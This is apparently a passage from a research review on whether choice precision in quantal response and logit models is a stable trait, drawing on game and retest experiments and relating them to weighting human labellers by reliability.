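| Experiment | Risk aversion (r) | Noise (μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs (1995), three games | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| Goeree and colleagues, one game | 0.44 | 0.150 |
| McKelvey and colleagues, four games | 0.43 | 0.042 |

The estimates of risk aversion are nearly identical, but the noise estimates differ by a factor of 15. Goeree and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from differences in payoff scales, players and procedures. Ochs, for instance, paid people in lottery tickets, which are hard to convert into cents. The estimates therefore don't show that one group was 15 times as noisy as another. Still, a researcher who used the noise level from one of these experiments to predict choices in the next would have predicted badly.

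Some economists think there is no reason to expect a common λ. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) assumes that players become more precise with experience as long as their play remains stable. In some games, this can continue until they play almost perfectly. In others, more precise players begin to cycle through choices in response to one another, and precision stops rising at that point. This limit is a property of the game and does not depend on the scale of the payoffs once λ is adjusted for units.

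This would explain why quadrupling every payoff had so little effect. Compte says that a fixed λ cannot explain it, but the model with risk aversion and one noise level explains it fairly well. Compte's rule also does poorly on Game A. As λ rises step by step from 0, play becomes unstable at about 1.7, where QRE predicts that row players choose Up 88% of the time, but they chose it 64% of the time. Games that are harder to learn, such as the auctions Compte also studies, may still limit how precise people can become.

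Even for a single set of choices, the estimate of λ can depend on the estimation method. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) compares the two usual methods on one of Ochs's games, which has the same relative payoffs as Game D. One method finds the λ whose equilibrium is closest to both players' choices. The other calculates what each action was worth against the opponents' observed choices, then fits the logit rule.

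| Rounds | λ, equilibrium method | λ, observed-payoff method |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | Infinite | 0 |

In the last four rounds, the two methods give opposite extremes for λ. Row players chose Up 46% of the time and column players chose Left 29% of the time. The nearest equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of 50% and 20%, so the equilibrium method gives perfectly precise play. But because the row players chose Up slightly less than half the time, Left was the better reply, and the column players mostly chose Right. By the observed-payoff method, the players earned less than they would have by tossing coins, so λ is 0. Four rounds with 16 players is very little data, but the same thing can happen with any amount of data close to this equilibrium. In the earlier rounds, both methods give a λ that roughly doubled between the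 second block and the third, so players may have become more precise with practice, even though the game stayed the same.

### When the players differ from one another

McKelvey and colleagues also fitted a version of QRE in which each player has their own λ, and it fitted better than a version with one λ for everybody. This shows that players in the same game behave differently, but not that precision is a trait, because a player's λ in one game reflects both any lasting characteristics of the player and the particulars of that game and session.

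A player's fitted precision depends partly on their position in the game. In Game A, Up was worth about 13 cents more per round to row players than Down, given the column players' actual choices. For column players, the difference between actions was only about 3 cents. Yet row players chose their better action 64% of the time, while column players chose theirs 77% of the time. Fitting the logit rule to each role separately gives a λ of about 0.5 for row players and 4.3 for column players. Someone who played only as a row player would therefore usually look much noisier than someone who played only as a column player, although both were Caltech students assigned to one of the two roles.

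Habits can also look like precision. A row player who chose Up in all 50 rounds because it was the top option would get an infinite λ if Up paid more. In another game with the better action at the bottom, the same habit would give this player a λ of 0. The matching pennies players in the experiment by Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie did tend to favour the top of the screen. A researcher can find such habits only by comparing the same players' ranks in several games.

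Ignoring differences between players also biases the estimate of λ. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved that if people with different precisions choose between two actions, the single λ that fits the whole group is lower than their average λ. The size of this bias depends on the payoff gap. For example, if half of a group has a λ of 1 and the other half has a λ of 3, the group's fitted λ can change between games with different payoff gaps even though no player's λ changes.

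| Payoff gap | Correct, λ = 1 | Correct, λ = 3 | Whole group | Single λ fitted to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 57.4% | 55.0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 84.2% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.99% | 97.6% | 1.2 |

When the gap is small, both halves of the group make many mistakes, and the fitted λ is close to the average of 2. When the gap is large, the less precise half makes nearly all the mistakes, and the fitted λ approaches that half's value of 1. A researcher who assumed that everyone was equally precise would conclude that precision had fallen by 40% between the smallest gap and the largest.

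Golman gives a more extreme example, starting from an experiment in which 214 people played a game with an obviously better action, worth 1 point more. They chose it 90% of the time, which corresponds to a single λ of 2.2. But a group in which half the people had a λ of about 1.4 and the other half had a λ of about 461 would also choose it 90% of the time. If this mixed group played for payoffs a hundred times smaller, the high-λ half would still choose the better action 99% of the time, while the others would be close to guessing. The single λ that fits the whole group would then be about 108. Choices in the original game can't distinguish the mixed group from a uniform one, so the first estimate of λ is of little use for predicting the next.

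The proof covers symmetric games with two actions. For games with more actions, Golman ran 8,013 simulations, and the fitted λ was below the true average in 93% of them. On average, the fitted λ was 85% of the true value.

In a simple choice between two options, a mixed group's λ can fall by up to a factor of four when the payoffs quadruple, even if each member's λ stays the same. The drop at Caltech, from 5.38 in Game A to 1.97 in Game C, is smaller than that. If some students were very precise and others nearly random, higher stakes would have had little effect on the choices of either. Game A is not symmetric, so Golman's theorem doesn't settle the matter. But a change in the group's λ cannot by itself refute the trait hypothesis, because each member's λ may have been stable.

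### Precision across 2,416 games

Four games are too few to find out what makes one game noisier than another. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used 2,416 two-by-two games with randomly generated payoffs between 1 and 50 points. Of the 4,900 people recruited online, 4,673 finished, making 93,460 decisions. Each person played 20 randomly chosen games, each against a new opponent, and got no feedback until the end. One game, picked at random, determined a bonus of up to 50 cents.

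In one of their examples, a player who chooses A gets 17 or 30 points, depending on what the opponent does, and a player who chooses B gets 34 or 15. A player who assumes the opponent is equally likely to make either choice values B only 1 point more than A. A player who looks at the opponent's payoffs sees that the opponent never does worse by making the choice that gives the player 34 points for B and 17 for A, and so values B 17 points more. With a precision of 0.2 per point, the logit rule predicts that the first player chooses B 55% of the time and the second 97%. So even when a researcher sets every payoff, the value gap depends on how far ahead the player thinks.

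Zhu and colleagues allowed for this with level-k models, which they combined with risk aversion and logit noise. In a level-k model, a level-1 player responds to an opponent who chooses at random, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. To judge the models, the researchers trained a neural network to predict choices from the payoffs, with no theory of behaviour built in. They scored each model on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and the neural network gets 100%.

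| Model | Share of the neural network's improvement |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, same noise in every game | 82% |
| Level 2, same noise in every game, separate belief about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| Level 2, own noise and belief about the opponent's noise vary by game | 96% |
| As above, with the mix of levels also varying by game | 97% |

In the last two models, a second neural network takes a game's payoffs as input and sets the noise for that game, and the logit rule then produces the choices. Each person got a random selection of games, so differences between games are unlikely to come from different kinds of people playing them. The improvement from 86% to 96% is therefore good evidence that the game affects how closely people follow their expected payoffs. Part of that improvement comes from also letting people's beliefs about their opponents' noise vary between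 games. When only their own noise varied, the models scored 87% or 91%, depending on the assumed level of reasoning.

To find out why choices were noisier in some games, the researchers regressed the estimated noise on features of the payoffs, using a method that drops features that add little. They combined the remaining features into a complexity index. A game scores higher, for example, if finding the best action takes more steps of reasoning about the opponent, or if each action is better in some respects and worse in others. The index also includes the number of equilibria and the inequality between the players' payoffs. In games with a high score, choices responded less strongly to differences in expected payoff.

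The index has some support from data other than choices. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index, with a correlation of 0.21. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, who also said how sure they were that they had made their best choice. The index had a correlation of 0.23 with response time and 0.24 with stated uncertainty. It seems to reflect real difficulty, but these relationships are weak, accounting for only about 4% to 6% of the variation between games in how slow or unsure people were.

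Payoff size may be a complication here too, because the spread and scale of the payoffs are among the features that predict noise. If people pay more attention to relative than to absolute payoffs, as the Caltech students did, games with large payoffs will have a low precision per point whether or not they are difficult.

The study focused on differences between games and treated all players of a game as one, fitting the proportion of people who chose each action from about 39 choices per game. Some of the variation it attributes to games could be Golman's bias, because the fitted precision of a mixed group changes with the payoff gap, which differs from game to game. The results also cannot show whether complexity lowers everyone's precision equally or changes which players are more precise than others.

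### How well a fixed λ predicts

The same results can also support a fixed λ. A model with the same parameters in all 2,416 games still achieved 82% of the neural network's improvement, which may be enough for many purposes.

In *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) tested this across ten published datasets containing 13,863 observations from 142 games. They converted all payoffs to expected cents, because λ fitted to payoffs in cents is a hundredth of λ fitted to the same payoffs in dollars. They then fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on others.

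The fitted parameters, including precision, varied from dataset to dataset, and some datasets gave much less exact estimates than others. After pooling the ten datasets, the researchers could estimate every parameter within a narrow range. The pooled value can still be wrong for individual datasets, because adding data makes the estimate of an average more exact even when the datasets differ. For example, in one of their models, the average number of steps that people think ahead was between 0.70 and 0.76 in the pooled data, but 1.43 in the dataset from the earliest experiment.

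The pooled value nevertheless predicted well. The model that Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend has two parameters, a λ of 0.20 for each cent of payoff, shared by everyone, and an average of 1.12 steps of reasoning. With this λ, a person picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if it is worth 5 cents more and 88% of the time if it is worth 10 cents more. On games left out of the fitting, the model's log-likelihood was 110.5 better than random guessing. A five-parameter model that gave different precisions to people at different levels of reasoning scored 108.7, and the best variant, with seven parameters, scored 113.5. Adding more kinds of precision sometimes made predictions worse, because the extra parameters fitted chance patterns in the games used for fitting.

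So a fixed λ may be adequate when the new games resemble the old ones. The games in these datasets are closely alike. All 142 have two players who each choose once, at the same time, 108 give each player exactly three actions, and a point was worth between 1 and 10 cents. Even then, Wright and Leyton-Brown offer their values only as a starting point and advise refitting the model for each application, because behaviour varies between groups of people.

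## Game experiments: whether the same players keep their rank

Reliability weighting depends on whether the most precise people on one task are still the most precise on the next. Researchers can't learn this from group estimates of λ, so they have to follow the same people through several games.

Most experiments that test whether players keep their rank have measured level instead of precision. In the level-k models that Zhu and colleagues also used, a player's level is the number of steps of reasoning about what the other player will do. Level-0 players choose at random. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, distinguish level from precision (λ), which is how strongly a player responds to payoffs. A level-1 player who always makes the best reply to a random opponent has no choice noise, so they are more precise than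 a level-2 player who reasons further ahead but often slips. Evidence about levels therefore bears on precision only by analogy, in that researchers estimate both from a person's choices in one task and would like to use them in another.

### Two families of games

In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) had 116 Ohio State University students play ten games without feedback. Four were undercutting games. In the first, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. A player who picks 4 wins $10 from an opponent who picked a higher number, and a player who picks 1, 2 or 3 wins $10 from an opponent who picked exactly one more. A level-1 player picks 4 because it is the best choice against a random opponent. A level-2 player expects this and picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and anyone who reasons further picks 1, the Nash equilibrium.

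The other six were guessing games, which Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used in an earlier experiment. In one, a player guesses a number from 100 to 500 and earns more the closer that guess is to 0.7 times the opponent's guess. The opponent guesses from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the player's guess. A level-1 player expects the opponent's guess to average 600 and so guesses 420. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent to guess 390 and so guesses 273.

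The researchers assigned each student a level in every game. In the undercutting games, 39% of students had the same level in all four games, and a student's level in one game matched their level in another 58% of the time, compared with 26% if levels were random. In the guessing games, only 6% had the same level in all six, and levels matched 35% of the time, barely above the 31% expected by chance. When the researchers estimated one level per student for each family of games, the two levels matched 27% of the time, slightly less than chance.

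To test ranks directly, they also compared every pair of students across every pair of games. They counted how often the student with the higher level in one game also had the higher level in the other, and how often the order reversed. In the remaining cases, the two students tied in at least one game.

| Comparison | Same order | Reversed order | Reversals, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between undercutting games | 45.3% | 13.2% | 23% |
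| Between guessing games | 22.2% | 19.9% | 47% |
| Undercutting family against guessing family | 22.7% | 25.0% | 52% |
| Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games | 26.7% | 14.8% | 36% |

If levels were random, the last column would show 50%. So knowing which player reasoned further in the undercutting games did not help predict which would reason further in the guessing games.

This result is weaker evidence of a very large person-by-task interaction than it first appears. A score that doesn't carry over even between similar games can hardly predict anything in a different family, and it is doubtful that the guessing games measured a level at all. Only 14% of guesses exactly matched the prediction for any level above 0. For the rest, the researchers chose the level that made the guess most probable, and their noise model tends to assign scattered guesses to level 1. Of the 43 students who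 kept one level in at least four of the six games, 37 were at level 1.

The undercutting games have the opposite problem, because they are so alike that they come close to a retest in the same session. Each level corresponds to the same number in three of the four games, so a student could keep the same level by repeating a number.

The last row of the table comes from Georganas and colleagues' reanalysis of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's earlier guessing experiment, in which ranks were more stable. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave participants 19 screens of instructions and excluded anyone who failed a test on calculating best replies. The Ohio students got five printed pages and no test. When Georganas and colleagues estimated each player's level in the earlier data from eight games instead of one, ranks became nearly as stable as in the undercutting games. In their own data, using up to three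 games per estimate made no difference. How well players keep their rank may therefore depend on training and selection as well as on the game.

### Quizzes and rules of thumb

Before the games, the Ohio students took five quizzes, including an IQ test, a memory test and the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. Most of the quizzes did not predict levels in either family of games. In the undercutting games, students with low levels did worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. In the guessing games, scores on the reflection test differed between levels, but students at level 2 did best rather than those at the highest levels.

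The reflection test was better at predicting how much a student's choices would earn on average against the other students. These earnings may be closer to what matters for precision, since a precise player follows payoffs. Students with higher levels didn't earn more overall. Level 2 was the most profitable because most opponents played like level 1, and students who reasoned further were preparing for opponents they rarely faced.

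Georganas and colleagues conclude that people have several rules of thumb for games and that different games trigger different ones. A table of payoffs, or practice at working out best replies, may prompt people to think in levels, while a guessing game with short instructions prompts something else. Their evidence includes a guessing game whose payoffs they changed so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did. Very few students chose that guess, and guesses overall barely changed, which suggests that most students were not working out best replies in the first place. The study does not identify the rule they used instead.

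If labellers work in a similar way, one who checks facts when comparing medical answers might just choose the longer of two essays. That labeller's precision on the first task would be a poor guide to their precision on the second. Estimates of λ can also differ by a factor of ten between games. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) explains such differences by changes in which option stands out, with λ itself unchanged.

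### Earlier evidence that levels persist

Georganas and colleagues review two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In a 1995 study, Stahl and Wilson estimated each player's type from nine games and checked it against three others. They called a player stable if, based on the three other games, the player had at least a 15% probability of being the same type. Of the 48 players, 35 met this standard.

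This test is very lenient. If a method learned nothing from the last three games and gave each of the six types an equal probability of 17%, every player would pass. A player could also pass when the second set of games indicated a different type with 85% probability. The result is compatible with stable types but is weak evidence for them.

The other, stronger result comes from Chong, Camerer and Ho, who had people play 22 matrix games in a fixed order. Camerer later told Georganas and colleagues that players' average level in the first half predicted their average level in the second with an R² of 0.37 (a correlation of about 0.61). That is high enough for a player's unadjusted first-half level to predict their second-half level better than the group average does. The correlation held even though average levels rose with practice.

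But each of these averages combines eleven games, which cancels out much of the variation from one game to the next. If all the games were equally correlated, a correlation of 0.12 between single games would produce a correlation of 0.61 between the two halves. An average can therefore be useful even when players' levels persist only weakly from game to game. The players also did all 22 games in one experiment, and the games were all of one kind, so the result cannot show that levels carry over to another kind of game or another day.

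### Do people have a fixed level at all?

Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, designed an experiment to answer this without first estimating anyone's level. They had 224 students at the University of Valencia play 20 games, four from each of five classes.

One class of games was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount from 110 to 200 and both receive the lower claim. The player who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty. The size of the bonus and penalty is either 20 or 80 and can differ between the two players.

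A level-1 player expects a random claim from the opponent and so looks only at their own bonus. Their best claim is about 165 if the bonus is 20, and 110 if it is 80. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, whose claim depends on the opponent's bonus, so they look only at that bonus and undercut the claim they expect. Higher levels alternate in the same way, so anyone with a fixed level above 0 should respond to one bonus but not both.

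In the three classes of games that allow the test, about 20% of students, on average, behaved like consistent level-1 players within a class, and 2% like consistent level-2 players. Only one of the 224 students fitted the same level in all three classes. Carelessness is unlikely to explain these low rates, because in an auction game at the end of the session, students avoided options that were certain to be worse than another in 98% of their choices.

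A student with a fixed level could still have failed the test through choice noise. To allow for this, Cooper and colleagues fitted a model in which everyone above level 0 responds to payoffs with logit noise, and some people change level. In a working version of the paper, they estimated that 43% of students drew a new level for every game, 46% drew a new one for every class of games, and only about one in ten had a fixed level. The model does not assign levels to individuals, a step that can exaggerate inconsistency. If a researcher identified people's levels with 90% accuracy in each of five classes, 41% of perfectly consistent people would appear to change level at least once.

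The study therefore strengthens Georganas and colleagues' negative result and shows how a change of approach can look like choice noise. When Cooper and colleagues required every player in the model to have a fixed level, the estimated λ dropped from 0.175 to 0.076. At a payoff gap of 10, that drop lowers the predicted chance of picking the better of two options from 85% to 68%. Similarly, a labeller who carefully applies one standard to code and another to poetry would get a low β from a model that assumes a single standard.

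People can change level and still keep their rank on average. For example, someone who alternates between levels 1 and 2 ranks above someone who alternates between 0 and 1. Cooper and colleagues found a modest effect of this sort. Students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were just as likely to change level, but they used higher levels more often. The estimates imply that someone at the tenth percentile on the test played at random in roughly 37% of games, compared with about 25% for someone at the ninetieth. Playing at random means having a precision of 0, so this is some evidence of a lasting difference between people that would affect reliability.

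### The part played by opponents

Levels may also be less stable than precision because they depend on what a player thinks of the opponent. A player who can think three steps ahead has no reason to do so against someone who seems to be guessing. In the undercutting games, the Ohio students played at higher levels against the opponent with the best quiz scores than against the one with the worst. Labellers comparing two answers have no opponent, so this source of instability doesn't apply to them.

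Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, controlled players' expectations about their opponents by pairing them with computers and telling them the computers were fully rational. People reasoned further against the computers than against other people, and their levels of reasoning were relatively stable across games when the opponents were computers. This suggests that some of the earlier instability came from changing expectations, not from changes in how well people could reason.

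Expectations about opponents are unlikely to explain all the changes in level. Many students also changed level between nearly identical games, where, as Cooper and colleagues point out, people have little reason to revise their expectations. The choice of game can also distort the measurement. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) found that classifications of the same people contained fewer errors in games designed to identify levels than in the standard ones.

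### Evidence on precision itself

Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at Caltech and the University of California, Los Angeles play 17 matrix games once each, then compared a model in which everyone has the same λ with one in which λ varies from person to person.

Within each game, letting λ vary between players made no significant difference. When the researchers pooled all 17 games, they rejected a common λ (p < 0.001). In the best-fitting version, players' λ values were spread evenly from 0 to 0.24 per point of payoff. If two options were 10 points apart, the least precise player would choose at random and the most precise would pick the better one 92% of the time.

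Despite these large differences, letting λ vary barely improved the model's fit. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and a perfect match to the observed frequencies scores 100%, the model scored 50% with a common λ and 53% with a varying λ.

Rogers and colleagues fitted both models to the number of people who chose each action in each game, without tracking individuals, so even the significant result is not evidence that the same people stayed precise. The counts could have been identical if the most precise players in one game had been the least precise in the next. The better fit shows only that a mixture of precisions describes how choices respond to payoffs across the 17 games better than a single logit curve does. Errors that don't follow the logit rule could produce the same improvement even if everyone were equally precise.

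The experiment suggests that the evidence on levels may understate how stable precision is. Rogers and colleagues also fitted a cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k in which players believe their opponents are spread across all the lower levels. When the average level could differ between games, this model fitted better than QRE with a separate λ for each game. When each model had to use a single value for all 17 games, the hierarchy model lost 60% of its improvement over random choice, while QRE lost 30%. Precision therefore carried over between these games better than depth of reasoning did, at least for groups.

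The direct test would be to estimate each player's λ in two games and correlate the results, but no published study seems to do this. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) comes closer by estimating individual precision within one game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. Its model gives each player a starting precision and a rate at which it changes with experience. By the best estimates, precision rose for 22 of the 29 players who moved first, but for only 13 of the 29 who moved second. Starting precision was not clearly related to how fast precision changed, so players who began equally precise could end up with very different precision. With only 29 players in each role, the individual estimates may depend heavily on the model's starting assumptions, but they suggest that players' ranks can change with practice even within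 the same game.

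## Retest experiments: the same person on the same task again

Psychologists and economists have measured the same people's precision on two different days, which none of the game experiments did. They used simpler tasks, in which people divide money, choose between gambles or learn by trial and error which picture pays more. These tasks are closer to labelling because they have no opponent.

### The critical cost efficiency index

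Some of this research uses the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) instead of estimating β. The CCEI runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close a person's spending choices come to maximising one fixed utility function. Suppose Maya has 12 tokens to turn into money for herself and a friend. She chooses twice, and the prices switch in between.

| Choice | Price of £1 for Maya | Price of £1 for the friend | Maya's split | What her other split would cost |
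|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 token | 2 tokens | £2 for her, £5 for the friend | 9 tokens |
| Second | 2 tokens | 1 token | £5 for her, £2 for the friend | 9 tokens |

In the first choice, Maya could have bought the second split for 9 tokens and spent the other 3 on extra money for either person. By turning that down, she shows that she prefers the first split. Her second choice shows the opposite by the same reasoning, so no fixed set of tastes explains both. The contradiction disappears only if each budget counts as 9 tokens instead of 12, because the rejected split would then use up the whole budget. Her CCEI is therefore 9/12, or 0.75, as though she were willing to waste a quarter of her budget. Someone who always divides the money equally would buy £4 for each person both times and score 1, as would someone who always keeps everything.

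Unlike estimating β, calculating the CCEI doesn't require knowing the value gaps. It assumes only that a person's values stay the same from one choice to the next. But many people score close to its maximum of 1, and it depends on the worst contradiction in a set of choices, while β reflects all of them. The scale confound also still partly affects the CCEI, because a person with a strong preference for keeping everything has an easy rule to follow and may score higher than an equally careful person who has to weigh both sides.

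### Retests of the CCEI

In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested whether the CCEI ranks people the same way twice. In their first study, 53 people recruited online made 20 hypothetical choices about sharing money with their best friend at changing exchange rates. They then read some unrelated texts and made another 20 choices. Everyone did this with three displays: a diagram on which they picked a point on a line, a slider, and a list of five ready-made splits.

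The preregistered second study had 148 new people and 40 choices per round. About five months later, 97 of them returned for a third study and did two more rounds with the diagram. The table gives the consistency version of the ICC between two rounds in the same session.

| Study | People | Choices per round | Diagram | List | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
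| Second | 148 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Third | 97 | 40 | 0.52 | | |

By the usual convention, these values are poor to moderate. Over the five months between the second and third studies, the ICC was 0.51, almost the same as within a session. This is some evidence for a trait, because most of the instability appeared within minutes and did not build up over months. However, the five-month figure combined each person's two rounds into 80 choices, which should have made the scores more reliable and raised the ICC. Some of the differences between people may therefore have faded over the five months.

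The researchers also calculated the Houtman-Maks index, the largest number of a person's choices that fit together without contradiction. Its ICC ranged from 0.31 to 0.64 within sessions in the first two studies and was 0.53 over five months. The CCEI's sensitivity to one bad contradiction therefore does not fully explain the poor results.

They also appear in tasks other than sharing money. Nitsch and colleagues reanalysed five published datasets, which included choices about food and risky investments, and found ICCs for the CCEI between 0.18 and 0.50. Four of these datasets had only one round per person, so the researchers compared the two halves of each person's choices. Together, the eight datasets covered more than 1,600 people.

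### Three displays of one problem

Labelling companies often change their interfaces, so it matters whether a person's score carries over to a new display. Nitsch and colleagues compared people's scores on the diagram, the slider and the list within the same round. In the first study, the ICC between displays was 0.07 in the first round and 0.36 in the second. In the larger study, it was 0.41 and 0.37.

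Unreliable scores can't agree closely with anything, so these figures can suggest a large person-by-task interaction even if changing how people enter the same decision has little effect. In the larger study, the ICC for repeating the same display averaged 0.48, so 0.41 and 0.37 are about 80% of the value expected if the display made no difference to people's ranking. Most of the disagreement between displays was there even when the display stayed the same. The 0.07 is harder to explain this way, but with 53 people its 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.30, and the larger study did not reproduce it.

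### Too much noise or too little difference

An ICC can be low because a person's repeated scores vary a lot or because people hardly differ from one another. Nitsch and colleagues favour the second explanation. Most participants were highly consistent, and in rounds of at least 20 choices, a person's repeated CCEI scores typically varied by about 15% of their average. The task could detect very noisy choices, since more than 99.9% of simulated random choosers in the second study contradicted themselves, but it could not tell participants apart.

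However, a 15% error is small only relative to the whole scale. For someone with a CCEI of 0.9, it is about 0.135, more than the distance to a perfect score. An ICC of 0.5 also means, by definition, that error contributes as much variance as the lasting differences between people. Whether the error is too large or the differences are too small is partly a matter of description, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. If nearly everyone is close to the ceiling, a harder task should separate people better, and the researchers suggest difficult decisions, stress or time pressure. For the same reason, a batch of obvious comparisons would be a poor test of labellers.

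Nitsch and colleagues also tried to remove careless mistakes. In the third study, they showed people ten of their earlier choices from each round and let them choose again. If careless mistakes were making the scores unreliable, this should have made them more reliable. Instead, the ICC fell from 0.52 to 0.44, and the average CCEI fell slightly. The researchers count this as evidence against measurement error, but it is weak, because people whose choices become less consistent are probably not correcting mistakes, and their second attempts may have been as noisy as their first. An earlier experiment by Breig and Feldman found that revision made choices more consistent, and Nitsch and colleagues accept that a better procedure might improve reliability.

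Their most discouraging result for reliability weighting is that using a person's own score to predict another of their scores was about half as accurate as assuming the person was average. With ICCs of around 0.5, the two predictions should be equally accurate if scores are equally spread across rounds. Unequal spread could explain part of the discrepancy, because an extreme score from a round with widely spread scores is a bad guess for a round in which everyone scores close together. A developer using raw scores would have done better to treat everyone as average, though shrinking the scores toward the average would avoid most of the loss.

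### Retests of β in learning tasks

In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) retested β itself, which psychologists call the inverse temperature. In one task, 69 people made 160 choices between pairs of pictures. The better picture in each pair had a 70% or 80% chance of winning money or avoiding a loss. In the other task, 47 other people made 250 choices between a circle and a square, and the better shape changed from time to time without warning. Everyone repeated their task five weeks later.

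Participants had to learn the options' values from the results of their choices, so the researchers inferred the value gap on each trial from a learning model and put it into the logit rule. In the model, a person adjusts an option's value whenever its payoff differs from what they expected. The researchers estimated β in three ways. The simplest method finds the best-fitting parameters for each person separately. The second also considers which parameter values are typical, to avoid extreme estimates. The third, hierarchical Bayesian estimation, fits the group and its members together, which shrinks each person's estimates toward the group average.

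To find out how high the ICCs could be, Schaaf and colleagues simulated 100 people doing each task twice with unchanged parameters. The table gives the results for the simpler of the two models they examined most closely.

| Estimation method | Pictures, real people | Pictures, stable simulated people | Shapes, real people | Shapes, stable simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
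| Using typical values | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The retest result depends heavily on how β is estimated. Separate estimates for each person would lead a researcher to conclude that β has nothing to do with the person, but hierarchical estimates from the same choices give an ICC of 0.42 in one task and 0.61 in the other. Separate estimates probably do badly because a few lucky or unlucky choices can push a person's β to an extreme.

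Even with the best method, β estimates were less stable for real people than for simulated ones. Dividing the real ICC by the simulated one gives a rough estimate of how stable β itself was, leaving out the error from a limited number of choices. The result is about 0.5 for the pictures and 0.7 for the shapes. Over the same five weeks, the ICC was 0.60 for a reasoning test of ten puzzles and between 0.67 and 0.93 for personality questionnaires, so a person's β on the shapes task was about as stable as their reasoning score.

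The conclusion also depends on the learning model. In the second model, people learn about the option they rejected as well as the one they chose. With this model and the typical-values method, β had an ICC of 0.71 on the shapes task, slightly above the 0.68 for stable simulated people, so there is no sign that β changed. Schaaf and colleagues also excluded anyone who was right less than 55% of the time. This was reasonable, because nobody can estimate learning from guesses, but it removed the noisiest people and so may have reduced the differences between people that an ICC depends on.

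*Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) reports similar results from a later retest. The six-week ICCs for how strongly learned values guided people's choices were 0.47 in two of three tasks of this kind and 0.11 in the third.

Schaaf and colleagues suggest that people may change their strategy between sessions rather than their precision. Someone might keep learning throughout the first session, but settle on one picture early in the second and stop paying attention to the results. A model that assumes continuous learning would then give that person a different β in the second session. Similarly, a model with fixed levels of reasoning made players who changed level look noisy.

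### How practice changes noise

A retest also gives people practice. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024), people repeatedly chose between the same pairs of gambles without learning the results. In the first experiment, the 155 people analysed went through the set four times in one session. In the second, the 28 people analysed went through a different set twelve times, over three days in one week.

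People gave the same answer to a repeated question 81% of the time in the first experiment and 76% in the second. An 81% match rate is what we would expect if people picked their favoured gamble 89% of the time. Changing the order of the questions did not affect consistency in either experiment. The researchers tested this by repeating some blocks of questions in the same order and others in a different order, because a £5 prize may look good after a run of small prizes and bad after a run of large ones. Shuffling a labeller's comparisons therefore seems unlikely to account for much of their inconsistency, at least if the comparisons work like choices between gambles.

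Answers matched more often when the two blocks were closer together, which suggests that people's preferences or strategies drift. In the second experiment, a night between two blocks had no effect beyond that of the number of blocks separating them. A developer who repeats questions after only a few minutes may therefore overestimate how consistent a labeller will be across a long project.

People also became more consistent as they went on, but they did not pick the gamble with the higher average payoff more often. They picked it less often in the first experiment, by 1.7 percentage points per block, and the rate did not change reliably in the second. Instead, people increasingly avoided the worst outcome. In the first experiment, where both gambles had the same possible prizes, they moved towards the one with the smaller chance of the lowest prize. In the second, they moved towards the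 gamble whose lowest prize was higher.

Practice could affect labellers in the same way. Someone who settles on choosing the longer answer will contradict themselves less. If the developer estimates values from that person's own choices, β will rise even though the person is no better at judging answers. If the developer instead compares the choices with trusted correct answers, β may fall.

Spicer and colleagues did not test whether the most consistent people stayed the most consistent. Practice would not change that ranking if it helped everyone equally. But *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) shows how practice can disrupt a ranking. In its experiment, 103 people played a game in which robots pass through a scanner. Players learned from points won and lost which robots to repair by pressing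 a key and which to leave alone. They played again after 3, 14 and 28 days.

With practice, most players came close to a perfect score, so their scores could differ little, and the retest reliability of some of the model's parameters was as low as 0.38. The researchers kept players learning by redesigning the game to have 24 robots that each appeared about ten times, instead of eight that each appeared 30 times. With 110 new people, practice had much less effect, and reliability ranged from 0.70 to 0.99. The model's parameters include sensitivity to reward and to punishment, which play the same role as β, so this is good evidence that the design of a task can cause poor retest reliability.

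### Asking people how reliable they are

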